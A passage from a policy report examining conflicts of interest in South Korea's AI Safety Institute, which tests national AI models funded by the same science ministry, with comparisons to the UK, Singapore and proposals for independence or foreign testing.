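| South Korea | None | Safety counted in competition scores, with no separate result | Yes, the science ministry |
| India | None | None known | Yes, the IT ministry |
| Japan | None | None known | Yes, for models that the economy ministry funds |
| Singapore | None | SEA-LION, for cultural bias | Partly, through the authority that works with both |

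### One government as funder, user and examiner

The overlap is unusually close in South Korea. The science ministry pays for the national models, sets the competition's rules and oversees the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), which houses the safety institute. ETRI also competed as a member of NC AI's consortium, and announced that it was training a 100-billion-parameter model for the national project. In the first round, the safety institute therefore helped evaluate a model that its parent organization was building. The ministry eliminated NC AI in January, so there is no sign that the connection helped the consortium.

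The Korea AI Safety Institute also has roles that are in tension with its work as an examiner. One of its stated aims is to help domestic AI companies become competitive and enter the global market, and its *AI Safety Policy* lists a consulting service. If the institute advised a developer on its safeguards and later examined them, it would be assessing some of its own advice.

이 reported that people in the industry suspected the institute kept its results quiet partly because they would reveal how far the national models lagged behind foreign ones. In June, Kim promised to publish nearly all future results unless the company involved refused. This is an improvement, but the company with the worst results has the most reason to refuse. For a national model, the ministry could remove that veto by making publication a condition of funding.

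A government that uses a model has a further reason to avoid bad test results, because they may force it to withdraw a service it has just launched. It is also a poor judge of limits on itself, so an institute under a ministry might never test whether an official can use the model to list the government's critics.

There are still good reasons to keep the examiner close to government. Kim said the main unsolved problem is access to unreleased models, since companies don't grant it just because the institute wants to run tests. He hopes to get access through diplomacy and new rules. For national models, the state already has the leverage it needs. The Korean ministry could supply chips only on the condition that a model is safety tested before release, and it wouldn't have to wait for parliament to do so. The lack of any such test by August 2026 is therefore harder to excuse for these models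 than for OpenAI's or Google's.

Government can also supply expertise. Ministries know which records an assistant will access and what would happen if it sent the wrong letters, and security agencies know about threats they can't describe in public. In *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026), Kim argued that Korea needs both frontier technology and testing skill to be taken seriously abroad. This is plausible, since people who have trained a large model know better where its weaknesses may be. The argument is also convenient for Kim's institute, because its ministry is about to spend trillions of won on a frontier model.

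The UK shows that a government department can house a strong tester. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget equivalent to 121.6 billion won, about 14 times the Korean institute's 8.9 billion. The same department runs the Sovereign AI Fund, but that overlap has mattered less so far because the institute's best-known tests are of American models rather than anything the fund has backed.

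Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker from Korea's Democratic Party, wants to amend the AI Basic Act to make the safety institute legally independent, with control over its own hiring and budget. This would protect its staff from a ministry that dislikes a result, but it would not give them access to unreleased models, so the law would have to grant that access separately.

Governments could also have a foreign institute test their models. Kim would like Korea to test American and Chinese models if the two countries can't inspect each other's, though he calls this a hope for now. Similarly, Singapore's institute, which has already worked with Korea's on agents, could test Korean models before release and publish the results, and Korea's could do the same for SEA-LION. But no government is likely to give a foreign institute a model trained on military secrets.
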